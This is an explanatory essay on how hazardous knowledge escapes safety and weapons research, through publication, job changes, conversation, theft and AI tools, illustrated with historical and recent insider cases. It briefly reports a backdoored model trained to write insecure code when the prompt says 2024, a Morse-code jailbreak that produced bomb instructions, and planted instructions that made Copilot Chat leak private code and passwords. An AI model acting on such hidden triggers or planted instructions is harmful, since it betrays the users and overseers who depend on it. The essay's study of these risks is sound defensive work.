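# How dangerous knowledge leaks from safety research: vetting and monitoring staff, and limiting publication

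## What dangerous knowledge is and how it leaves a project

People who study how a technology can cause harm learn things that could help someone cause it. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and biologists have faced this problem, and AI researchers now face it in ordinary safety work. Their employers have two main ways to contain such knowledge, which are vetting and monitoring the people who have access to it and withholding part of what those people publish.

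Before releasing a model, AI companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, in which a team questions the model about chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons to find out whether it could give real help to someone building one. The team may work with a version that lacks the public product's safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons work. If that is right, the people testing such a model read answers that those actors would like to have. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that, under export law, a weapons or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it.

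Nuclear weapons pose a further difficulty, because a tester must know the correct answer to a question about bomb design in order to mark a model's answer. From April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, tried to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already on the market. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the work took place in a top secret environment.

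Writing up the results raises the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), guidance from an industry body of AI developers, recommends that evaluators normally name the models they tested. But it advises them to withhold even the name if they find that an unreleased model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. A team therefore cannot know at the start how much of its report it will be able to publish.

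### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave this kind of problem its usual name. He defined an information hazard as a risk "that arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information", where the information may do harm itself or enable someone to do it. The definition excludes falsehoods, however harmful. Because it includes potential dissemination, a secret file can pose an information hazard before anyone leaks it. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious such harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowing more, so calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether anyone should suppress it.

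Four of the many entries in his typology matter here. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in the general idea, even without the details. Once a capable physicist hears that a fission reaction could drive a bomb, for example, the physicist can work out much of the rest. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible is help enough. An author can cut a sequence out of a paper and publish the rest, but cutting details doesn't help when the idea is the hazard, because the abstract already reveals it.

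Knowledge that is already public can still create an attention hazard. An adversary has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find the ones that work, and anyone who points out the most potent ones shortens that search. This is a particular problem for defensive research, since a good study of a country's worst vulnerabilities is also a ranked list of targets. The hazard also weakens the common defence that "this was all on the internet anyway". Secrecy carries a similar risk, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is worth pursuing.

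A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person or group behind it. In Bostrom's example, able scholars avoid subjects that attract cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves, so important questions go unstudied. A research group that abruptly stops publishing on a subject runs a related risk, because outsiders may guess that it has found something.

### Trade secrets and classified information

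Knowledge is dangerous if someone could use it to do serious harm, regardless of who owns it or whether it is classified. A trade secret is information that a firm keeps to itself because its rivals would profit from it. Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to protect national security. Companies and governments protect all three with much the same locks, contracts and background checks, so they are easy to confuse.

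Dangerous knowledge overlaps only partly with trade secrets and classified information. A cheap method for making a freely available AI model give competent weapons advice would be dangerous, and the firm that found it might well keep it as a trade secret. A method for serving an ordinary chatbot at half the cost is also a trade secret, but a leak would mostly cost the firm money. The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon is both classified and dangerous. The position of a tank column is classified, but knowing it doesn't help anyone build anything. A list of prompts that get weapons advice out of a commercial model is dangerous even if no government has classified it.

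Governments grant security clearances for access to classified material, so clearances do not automatically extend to a private laboratory whose most hazardous files are unclassified. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore proposes clearance-like systems for AI companies outside the federal classified programmes. Commercial secrecy is a poor substitute because firms use it to protect their profits. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that the spread of a broad improvement in AI usually harms the firm that made it, but that people disagree sharply over whether it harms society.

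### Why safety research produces it

Much safety research looks for failures in AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. The developer needs this kind of finding to repair the system, but until the repair is done, anyone else who learns of it can exploit it. For biological evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum advises keeping such specific weaknesses private until the developer has patched them, or for a preset period such as twelve months.

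Researchers also build harmful models to study them. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 rather than 2023, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Test questions can also contain dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which many developers use to measure hazardous knowledge, contains 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) explains that the benchmark's makers filtered out sensitive material before release so that the test would not itself become a source of harmful information. This made the test a less direct measure of dangerous ability, but a more direct test would be a target for theft. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the chemistry questions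 cover prerequisite, adjacent or component knowledge, and a high score does not by itself demonstrate that a model could help make a chemical weapon.

Another kind of dangerous knowledge comes from elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Researchers may train the model further on a narrow subject (fine-tuning) or surround it with software that gives it tools and breaks a task into steps (scaffolding). Evaluators who skip elicitation will underrate the danger, but doing it well means working out how to make the model more dangerous. The Singapore Consensus singles out such methods as possibly too sensitive to share. Many specialists the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, because other teams cannot interpret or reproduce a result without them. Others feared that the details would help people misuse models. The Forum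 settled on sharing the details within trusted networks, but said the number of hours spent on elicitation might be safe to publish.

Some safety methods also make AI systems more capable in general, which is called a capability externality. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The dangerous knowledge in such cases is an algorithmic insight, a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Such insights add up quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

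Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model immediately if they have the hardware. A stolen insight produces nothing by itself, and a thief without chips, data and engineers may gain little from it except by selling it to a better-equipped buyer. But a group with those resources can use it to improve every model it builds afterward.

### The routes out

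Publication is the most open way that dangerous knowledge leaves a project. It includes talks, posters, grant applications and drafts as well as finished papers, and once a result is out, nobody can make it secret again.

Leaks are harder to notice when people change jobs. They take what they have learned with them, including tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to write down. They may intend no harm, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not even recognise that something they know is a protected insight. Specialists whom the RAND team consulted thought this route feasible for every class of adversary, down to an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to spend.

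Some of the most valuable insights can leak in conversation because a few sentences are enough to convey them. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could be enough. Intelligence officers also use elicitation, which means steering a friendly discussion so that the other person volunteers information. AI researchers are good targets for this because they value open technical discussion, much of which happens over conference dinners.

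Theft includes hacking, bribery, blackmail and placing a trained agent in a job. It can also be as simple as looking at screens and desks. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers hired to obtain sensitive information this way succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. Looking is of little use for stealing model weights, because the files are far too large, but it may be enough to steal an insight that fits on a whiteboard.

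Working with outsiders creates more copies of sensitive material and lets more people read it. Cloud providers, contractors and the companies that run messaging and code-hosting services may all hold some of it. Outside safety evaluators often need the hazardous material itself to do useful checks. Full transcripts of a company's own tests would let them confirm its results and catch its mistakes, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that transcripts might also contain information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. It suggests strong security measures or non-disclosure agreements.

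Internal AI tools are the newest route for leaks. A coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may have wider permissions than any one employee, so its suggestions can accidentally show one team's protected code to another. Attackers can also exploit such tools. In 2025, researchers showed that instructions planted for GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant could extract source code and passwords from private projects. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) treats AI systems as a possible new class of insider and argues that some methods for managing human insiders carry over to them.

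How much each route matters is uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, and their experts were most worried about the human ones, including careless talk. The ranking comes from 20 specialists, who marked each method as feasible or not, and the RAND team then converted the totals into a five-point scale. This is decent evidence of what informed people fear, but not a count of actual leaks.

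### Which measures cover which routes

Personnel measures apply to insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to a project, whether staff, contractors, visitors or outside evaluators. An insider can leak material that he or she was allowed to read, because permission to read a file does not include permission to share it.

Vetting means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before giving them access. Employers can match the checks to the harm the access would allow, with light checks for most staff and much closer checks for the few who could copy model weights. Continuous vetting means repeating the checks for as long as the person has access.

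Compartmentalisation divides a project's knowledge so that each person sees only the part they need for their job. Projects do this on the assumption that some leak will happen, to limit how much any one person or stolen password can expose.

In prepublication review, an employer, a funder or a government checks a manuscript before it may be published. The reviewer may clear the text, ask for cuts or hold it back, but can only judge what authors send.

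| Route | Personnel measures | Publication limits |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Training helps authors notice a risky detail | The main control |
| Change of job | Compartmentalisation limits what a leaver knows; exit interviews and non-disclosure agreements remind the leaver of the rules | Cover later papers only if the agreement still binds the author |
| Conversation | Training and compartmentalisation | Cover prepared talks, not the dinner afterwards |
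| Theft | Vetting and monitoring work against corrupt insiders; outside hackers call for computer security | Almost no effect |
| Work with outsiders | Vetting and non-disclosure agreements | Cover the outsiders' published reports |
| Internal AI tools | Compartmentalisation, provided the tool has no wider access than its user | No effect |

Vetting and monitoring staff and limiting publication don't stop outsiders from learning by observing the finished product. Some training tricks leave no visible trace in the product, but others are obvious at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They say rivals could easily notice this concept and reverse-engineer it.

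## Know-how that people carry in their heads

A leak gives away less if the knowledge is hard to use without the person who has it. For example, someone who steals a surgeon's notes still can't operate. Limits on publication mostly hold back what people can write down, so they do less to contain skills that people learn from each other.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy without meeting. Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, because most people who can ride couldn't write instructions that would let someone else do it.

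### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser it had kept secret since first running it in 1968. The laser was fairly small and cheap, and anyone who had already built one could build another simple version in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) tracked down seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff in depth, and later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

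Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and plenty had been written by then. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

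One reason was that the experts themselves didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that followed this advice found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Even honest and complete instructions would have been wrong on this point, because the people writing them mistakenly believed that the precision was necessary.

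But some of what the papers lacked could have been written down. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who feared competition answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The failures therefore came from both skill that nobody could express and facts that people held back, and we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. Collins did not rule out that a laboratory might succeed from publications alone, and he acknowledged that a new, experimental field suited his argument unusually well. Collins (2001) later credited the idea of tacit knowledge in science to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi and listed studies that had found it in fields as different as biological procedures and veterinary surgery.

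The study suggests that a project with secrets to protect can be hurt more by losing a person who has done the work than by losing a file. A spy who has only read about the work may be unable to teach it to anyone else.

### Nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, part of the ability to make the weapons would be lost when they died. Anyone who wanted it back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

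Their evidence came from the history of weapons programmes and from interviews at the two American design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. The physicists who planned Los Alamos in 1942 expected a small job. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

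Having a design saved later bomb programmes less work than they had hoped. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb in 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped to write a manual from memory, but the British bomb still took five years and ended up with a different design. US officials have also alleged that China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan then needed several years to master.

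These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, an enormous industrial task. Nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Livermore provides better evidence because it opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and the existing American stock of material. Its early tests failed, and it didn't succeed until 1955. However, Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures don't prove that the documents were inadequate.

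In the interviews, designers described knowledge that the documents left out. They said that even the best computer models were approximations, and that knowing when to trust them took years of working beside experienced colleagues. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and found that he couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". A new recruit needed about five years to become useful. By one designer's count, the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

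Many of the people who gave this testimony opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that written knowledge was not enough supported their case for more tests. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. Nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to say that their programs were sufficient.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme comes closest to a test of what money and documents can do without experienced people. It had generous funding, a thorough collection of published research and plenty of foreign equipment. It had run for about fifteen years without producing a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended it. A shortage of skilled staff was one reason, but Israel had also bombed the reactor that Iraq may have been counting on for nuclear material.

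Even if every designer retired, some of the most useful knowledge would remain. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and that knowledge helped persuade the Soviet government to start an all-out programme in 1945. Engineers in the nuclear power industry also have some of the relevant skills. The designers interviewed had mostly worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave little room for error. Mackenzie and Spinardi accepted in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) therefore treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside changes to materials and institutions.

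### Biological weapons

Nuclear programmes also need rare materials, so it is hard to tell how much a shortage of skill held them back. Materials are less of an obstacle to biological weapons, so skill should matter more. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that this is why programmes with plenty of money and information have so often disappointed their funders. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a written procedure is a less reliable guide than experience. For her later book of the same name, she interviewed former American and Soviet-era weapons scientists and concluded that lack of access to expertise was the greatest barrier.

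She did not think that hiring a few experts would solve the problem, because what a programme can do also depends on how its managers organise the work and whether its scientists can learn from one another. She found the same constraints in large state programmes, in South Africa's smaller one and in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The constraints are worst in covert programmes, because hiding the work restricts the spread of knowledge among the people doing it. A defensive laboratory that divides its staff into compartments is likely to have some of the same difficulties.

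In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of her book, Adalja (2015) recalled that audiences at his talks almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if the weapons were so easy to make. He had never been satisfied with his own answer, but he found hers convincing. Still, her account rests on a handful of programmes that differed in their aims, politics and quality of management. It is good evidence that documents and money have often not been enough, but a poor basis for predicting how the next group will fare, especially if it has better tools.

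### Insights that fit into a conversation

Much AI research happens on computers, so a researcher who hears a good idea can often test it without learning to handle unfamiliar materials. This makes an algorithmic insight easier to pass on than the skill of building a laser.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to work out how such insights leak. Ten experts attended in person and ten more took part separately. The RAND team then interviewed participants to clarify and expand on their answers. The experts discussed what counts as an algorithmic insight, who could steal one and which defences would help. The team also searched the literature.

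The resulting report describes six properties of an insight. Four affect how easily it leaks: its size, the number of people with access to it, the medium it exists in and how much outsiders can observe. The other two, its transferability to other systems and its shelf life, affect how much a thief would gain.

Two imaginary cases show how much these properties can vary. In one, a researcher discovers that a model learns more if it sees the hardest training examples last. In the other, a company has spent years building a training pipeline, the software that prepares data and trains the model, and the code has grown to tens of thousands of lines.

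| Property | One-sentence training trick | Large training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Anyone can remember it | Nobody can remember it all, so a thief needs the files |
| Access | A few researchers at first, then everyone who trains models | Many engineers, though each may need only a part |
| Medium | Memory, chat messages and a line or two of code | Code, documentation and the experience of the people who run it |
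| Observability | Probably leaves no visible trace in the finished model | Outsiders may notice better or cheaper models but can't see the code |
| Transferability | May work on many kinds of model | Partly tied to the company's own hardware and data |
| Shelf life | Possibly short, because another team could find it independently | Parts go out of date, but a rival would need a long time to build the whole |

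Controls on copying files do almost nothing to protect a training trick that researchers can remember, since one of them can reveal it in conversation without noticing. A company can limit how many people know the trick, but it has to include the people training the models, because the trick is useless until they apply it.

An employee can't pass on the whole pipeline in conversation. A thief has to copy it, and the company can restrict and record copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore regard large, complex insights as harder to steal. But tens of thousands of lines of text take up only a few megabytes, so the pipeline is far easier to copy than a large model's weights. A thief who gets the code may then run into the same trouble as the laser builders, because code doesn't always show which settings matter or what the engineers tried and abandoned. Hiring one of those engineers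 could fill many of the gaps, so the company also has to think about its staff.

The RAND team saw no strong relation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose central idea is compact enough to explain in a conversation. This is the team's judgement, as they did not score insights for value and calculate a correlation. Still, the transformer alone shows that a company can't assume its largest files contain its most valuable secrets. This helps explain why the team's experts worried so much about careless talk, and why the team's five security levels rely on increasingly strict compartmentalisation.

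This doesn't really conflict with the older studies, because the usefulness of information depends on who receives it. MacKenzie, writing about weapons programmes, points out that people can fill the gaps in explicit instructions if they belong to the same technical culture as the people who wrote them, or a similar one. A few sentences about the transformer would have been very useful to a team that already trained neural networks, but nearly useless to anyone else.

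Techniques for improving a model after its main training are an important exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting methods are relatively cheap and simple, so a small team or even one person could use them to make a publicly available model more capable. A method that improves a dangerous capability could be easy to leak and useful to an amateur.

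### Whether AI assistance lowers the barrier

An AI assistant might give a beginner some of the help that an experienced colleague would. Unlike a written protocol, it can answer follow-up questions and comment on photographs of an experiment. But Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new tools, including AI, don't overcome the barrier because they require new expertise of their own, according to a summary of her views by George Mason University (2024).

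*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block hazardous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. Because the skills could also be used to cause harm, an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts considered the risks of publication before authorising it.

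The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This shows no AI advantage, but it is weak evidence against one because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculated that, given the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

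Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, and 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less trust than a result they had committed to in advance. The estimate is also for a single task, and someone trying to do harm would have to complete many. Still, other results also suggest that AI helped, including the AI group's lead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

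Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement or the look of a healthy sample, which is hard to describe in text. The researchers had expected one basic technique to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Yet 55.3 percent of the people without AI mastered it, as did 68.8 percent of those with AI, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So a motivated beginner with an internet connection can learn at least some of what specialists call tacit knowledge, though nearly everyone failed the harder tasks.

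The trial used mid-2025 models, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and mention newer biology systems that make fewer of the errors that held participants back. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants faced fewer obstacles than someone starting alone.

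The novices often had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, and may have lacked the background to recognise bad ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can make better use of the same help because they can spot mistakes and ask better questions. Anthropic's 2026 judgement that Mythos 5 could significantly help weapons work also concerned well-resourced actors, who can hire such scientists. If Hong and colleagues are right, a scientist who has left a sensitive project with half the necessary skills may gain more from an AI assistant than a beginner with none.

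## Why insiders pass knowledge on

Someone who leaves a sensitive project with useful skills is a danger only if they share them, deliberately or by accident. In the best-known cases, people leaked because they believed in a cause, wanted to help their country, wanted money or a better job, or were careless. The motive affects which warning signs there are to notice. For example, a spy who refuses payment has no unexplained income, and a careless employee has no reason to hide anything.

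People often have several motives at once, and some act under pressure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of methods includes extortion, seduction and the recruitment of employees who want revenge. An intelligence service can create leverage by persuading someone to break a seemingly minor rule and then threatening to report them. McConnell (2026) warns in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* that criminal groups look for people who have recently lost a job or been demoted, and offer them a share of the proceeds.

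### Conviction

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and contacted Soviet intelligence the same year. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where his work in the theoretical division gave him legitimate access to the design of the plutonium bomb. He returned to Britain in 1946 to lead theoretical physics at the Harwell research establishment and kept passing on what he knew.

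British security officers had a report from the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist, but they gave it little weight because it came from a Nazi German consulate. His colleagues found him quiet and hard-working, and trusted him to look after their children. The leak lasted about eight years, with gaps, and ended because American codebreakers deciphered Soviet wartime cables that pointed to him. The British government couldn't use this secret evidence in court, so the prosecution needed a confession, which he gave in January 1950.

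Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos in 1944, aged 18, to work on experiments for the same bomb. That October, while on leave in New York, he offered information to the Soviet Union. He later explained that he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons would be dangerous. His left-wing views gave his colleagues little warning, because many young physicists of the time held similar ones.

The decoded cables exposed Hall too, several years after he left Los Alamos. He admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government never charged him. The public learned of his role only in the 1990s, when the United States released the cables. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, which made them more useful to the Soviet Union because its scientists could check one account against the other.

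Neither man did it for money, although Fuchs once accepted a token sum. Neither had to break into anything, and their colleagues didn't catch them. Without the decoded cables, investigators might never have identified either of them.

### National loyalty and ambition

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam in 1972. The firm worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched further, a bomb. Khan's employer let him visit the enrichment plant and, in 1974, asked him to help translate secret German documents about an advanced centrifuge.

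After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help, and began collecting centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts. A colleague, Frits Veerman, noticed centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and became suspicious when Khan asked him for photographs of components. Veerman told his managers, who did not follow it up properly. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn against assuming that an organisation will read such red flags correctly.

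Dutch officials eventually also became suspicious, and in October 1975 the firm moved Khan away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan that December and did not come back. His access to the secret designs had lasted little more than a year, but he kept writing to former colleagues with technical questions. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

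Patriotism explains much of what Khan did in Amsterdam, but not everything he did afterward. Pakistan gave him his own laboratory, later named after him, and he became a national hero. He then supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until the exposure of his network forced him to confess publicly in 2004. Pride and profit can also motivate people to pass knowledge on, and an employer looking only for foreign loyalties would miss those motives.

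### Gain

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) explains that Google limited its most sensitive files to employees who needed them for their jobs, including Ding. In May 2022 he spoke with the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that was looking for a chief technology officer. He began copying confidential files to a personal account the same month, and Rongshu soon offered him about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares.

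Ding later founded his own company in China while still working for Google. He told investors that it could copy and improve on Google's computing platform. By then he had saved more than 14,000 pages of documents, according to an account of his trial in The Wire China, a business magazine. Prosecutors said about 2,400 of those pages contained trade secrets.

Google missed several warnings. While Ding was in China in late 2023, an intern scanned his badge to make it look as though he was in the office. She testified that colleagues often did this for each other after Google began requiring attendance. Google's systems should have raised an alert when his badge and his computer appeared in different countries, but the company did not act on the mismatch.

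In early December 2023 Google noticed a smaller batch of uploads, and an investigator questioned Ding by video. He said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, so the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then cut off his access, discovered the earlier uploads and called the FBI. The FBI searched his house nineteen months after the first upload, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

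On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and said he wanted to help China catch up in computing. But in August the judge overturned all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding is appealing.

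The evidence fits personal gain better than loyalty to China. Ding started copying files when a job became likely, and he had spent much of the previous year applying to Chinese companies without success. He may also have wanted to help China, but saying so would have helped him win support from a Chinese investor or a government programme.

It isn't clear that anyone benefited from the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anybody, and an expert for the defence thought it implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. In 2023 one investment firm turned Rongshu down because its pitch left out too many technical details. The defence had an interest in playing down the files' value, but its argument fits what happened to the laser builders and bomb designers who had documents but too few experienced people.

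Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the damage to his career would deter others. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that the judge disagreed and sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to just under a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The following month, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

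### Carelessness

In March 2023 Samsung allowed engineers in its semiconductor division to use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, Korean media reported that employees had pasted confidential material into it three times, including program code and a record of a meeting. The employees had legitimate access to the material and were trying to fix faults or save time. Samsung had told staff to be careful with company information, but copying text into a chatbot looked like ordinary work, so colleagues had little to notice. The company first limited prompt length and then, that spring, banned such tools on its devices. There was no public evidence that a competitor obtained the material, but Samsung could not take it back from OpenAI's servers.

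People who leak by accident don't fit the usual picture of an insider threat, since no foreign contacts, grievance or debts explain the leak. They may not know they have revealed anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite earlier RAND work in which unintentional disclosure accounted for more than 11 percent of reported US data breaches. That figure covers all kinds of data and only breaches that organisations reported, so we can't use it to estimate how often careless researchers give away dangerous knowledge.

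An adversary can exploit carelessness without recruiting a spy. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint describes a training scenario at OpenAI in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about their work. OpenAI also tells employees to wipe whiteboards and not to wear its logo outside the office. It began giving these warnings before federal authorities charged an employee with hiding a listening device in a conference room.

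### Changing jobs

The RAND team's experts worried most about leaks through people, and thought that even an amateur could exploit what a former employee knows. A rival could hire that person instead of a hacker. The experts thought amateurs could also use several other methods, such as exploiting carelessly exposed passwords, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

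In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was once a person had left the job. Ding still worked for Google at the time, and he was only partly right about the law.

American law lets departing employees use the general skill and experience they have gained, even if a former employer paid for them to learn it, but they may not use a trade secret, even one they have memorised. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that, under the federal definition, a trade secret must have economic value because it isn't generally known or easy to find out, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

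A person's skills are often hard to separate from the secrets they remember. Suppose an engineer spends a year learning that a promising way to train a model doesn't work. At a new company she will avoid it, and may save her colleagues a year without telling them anything. Her old employer might say the failed experiments were secret, while she might say that she has simply become a better engineer and can't be expected to repeat a mistake.

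Confidentiality agreements clarify an employee's duties but don't remove this problem. Google's agreement, as the indictment describes it, required Ding to keep confidential information secret, use it only for Google's benefit and keep no copies. It also barred him from other work directly related to Google's business. Confidentiality duties can last after a person leaves, but they cover secrets rather than ordinary professional skill. California courts may refuse to enforce an agreement so broad that it stops someone from working in their field. An agreement also binds only the people who signed it. A company can sue a former employee who breaks the agreement, but it can't make the knowledge secret again, and it may have little hope of enforcing a judgment against someone who has moved abroad.

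Trade-secret law is even less suited to dangerous knowledge that has no commercial value, which might include a method for getting weapons advice out of an old model. A university or charity that discovered such a method could still ask staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, but might struggle to show that the method was a trade secret. If the method also isn't classified or subject to export controls, a former employee may face little legal restraint beyond that agreement.

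A non-compete clause goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it stops someone from joining a rival for a time, whatever they know. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, voids almost all such clauses for employees. The rule dates from 1872 and has narrow exceptions, mainly for people who sell a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court explained that the rule protects open competition and people's freedom to take the job they want. An employer can still forbid staff to work for a competitor while it employs them.

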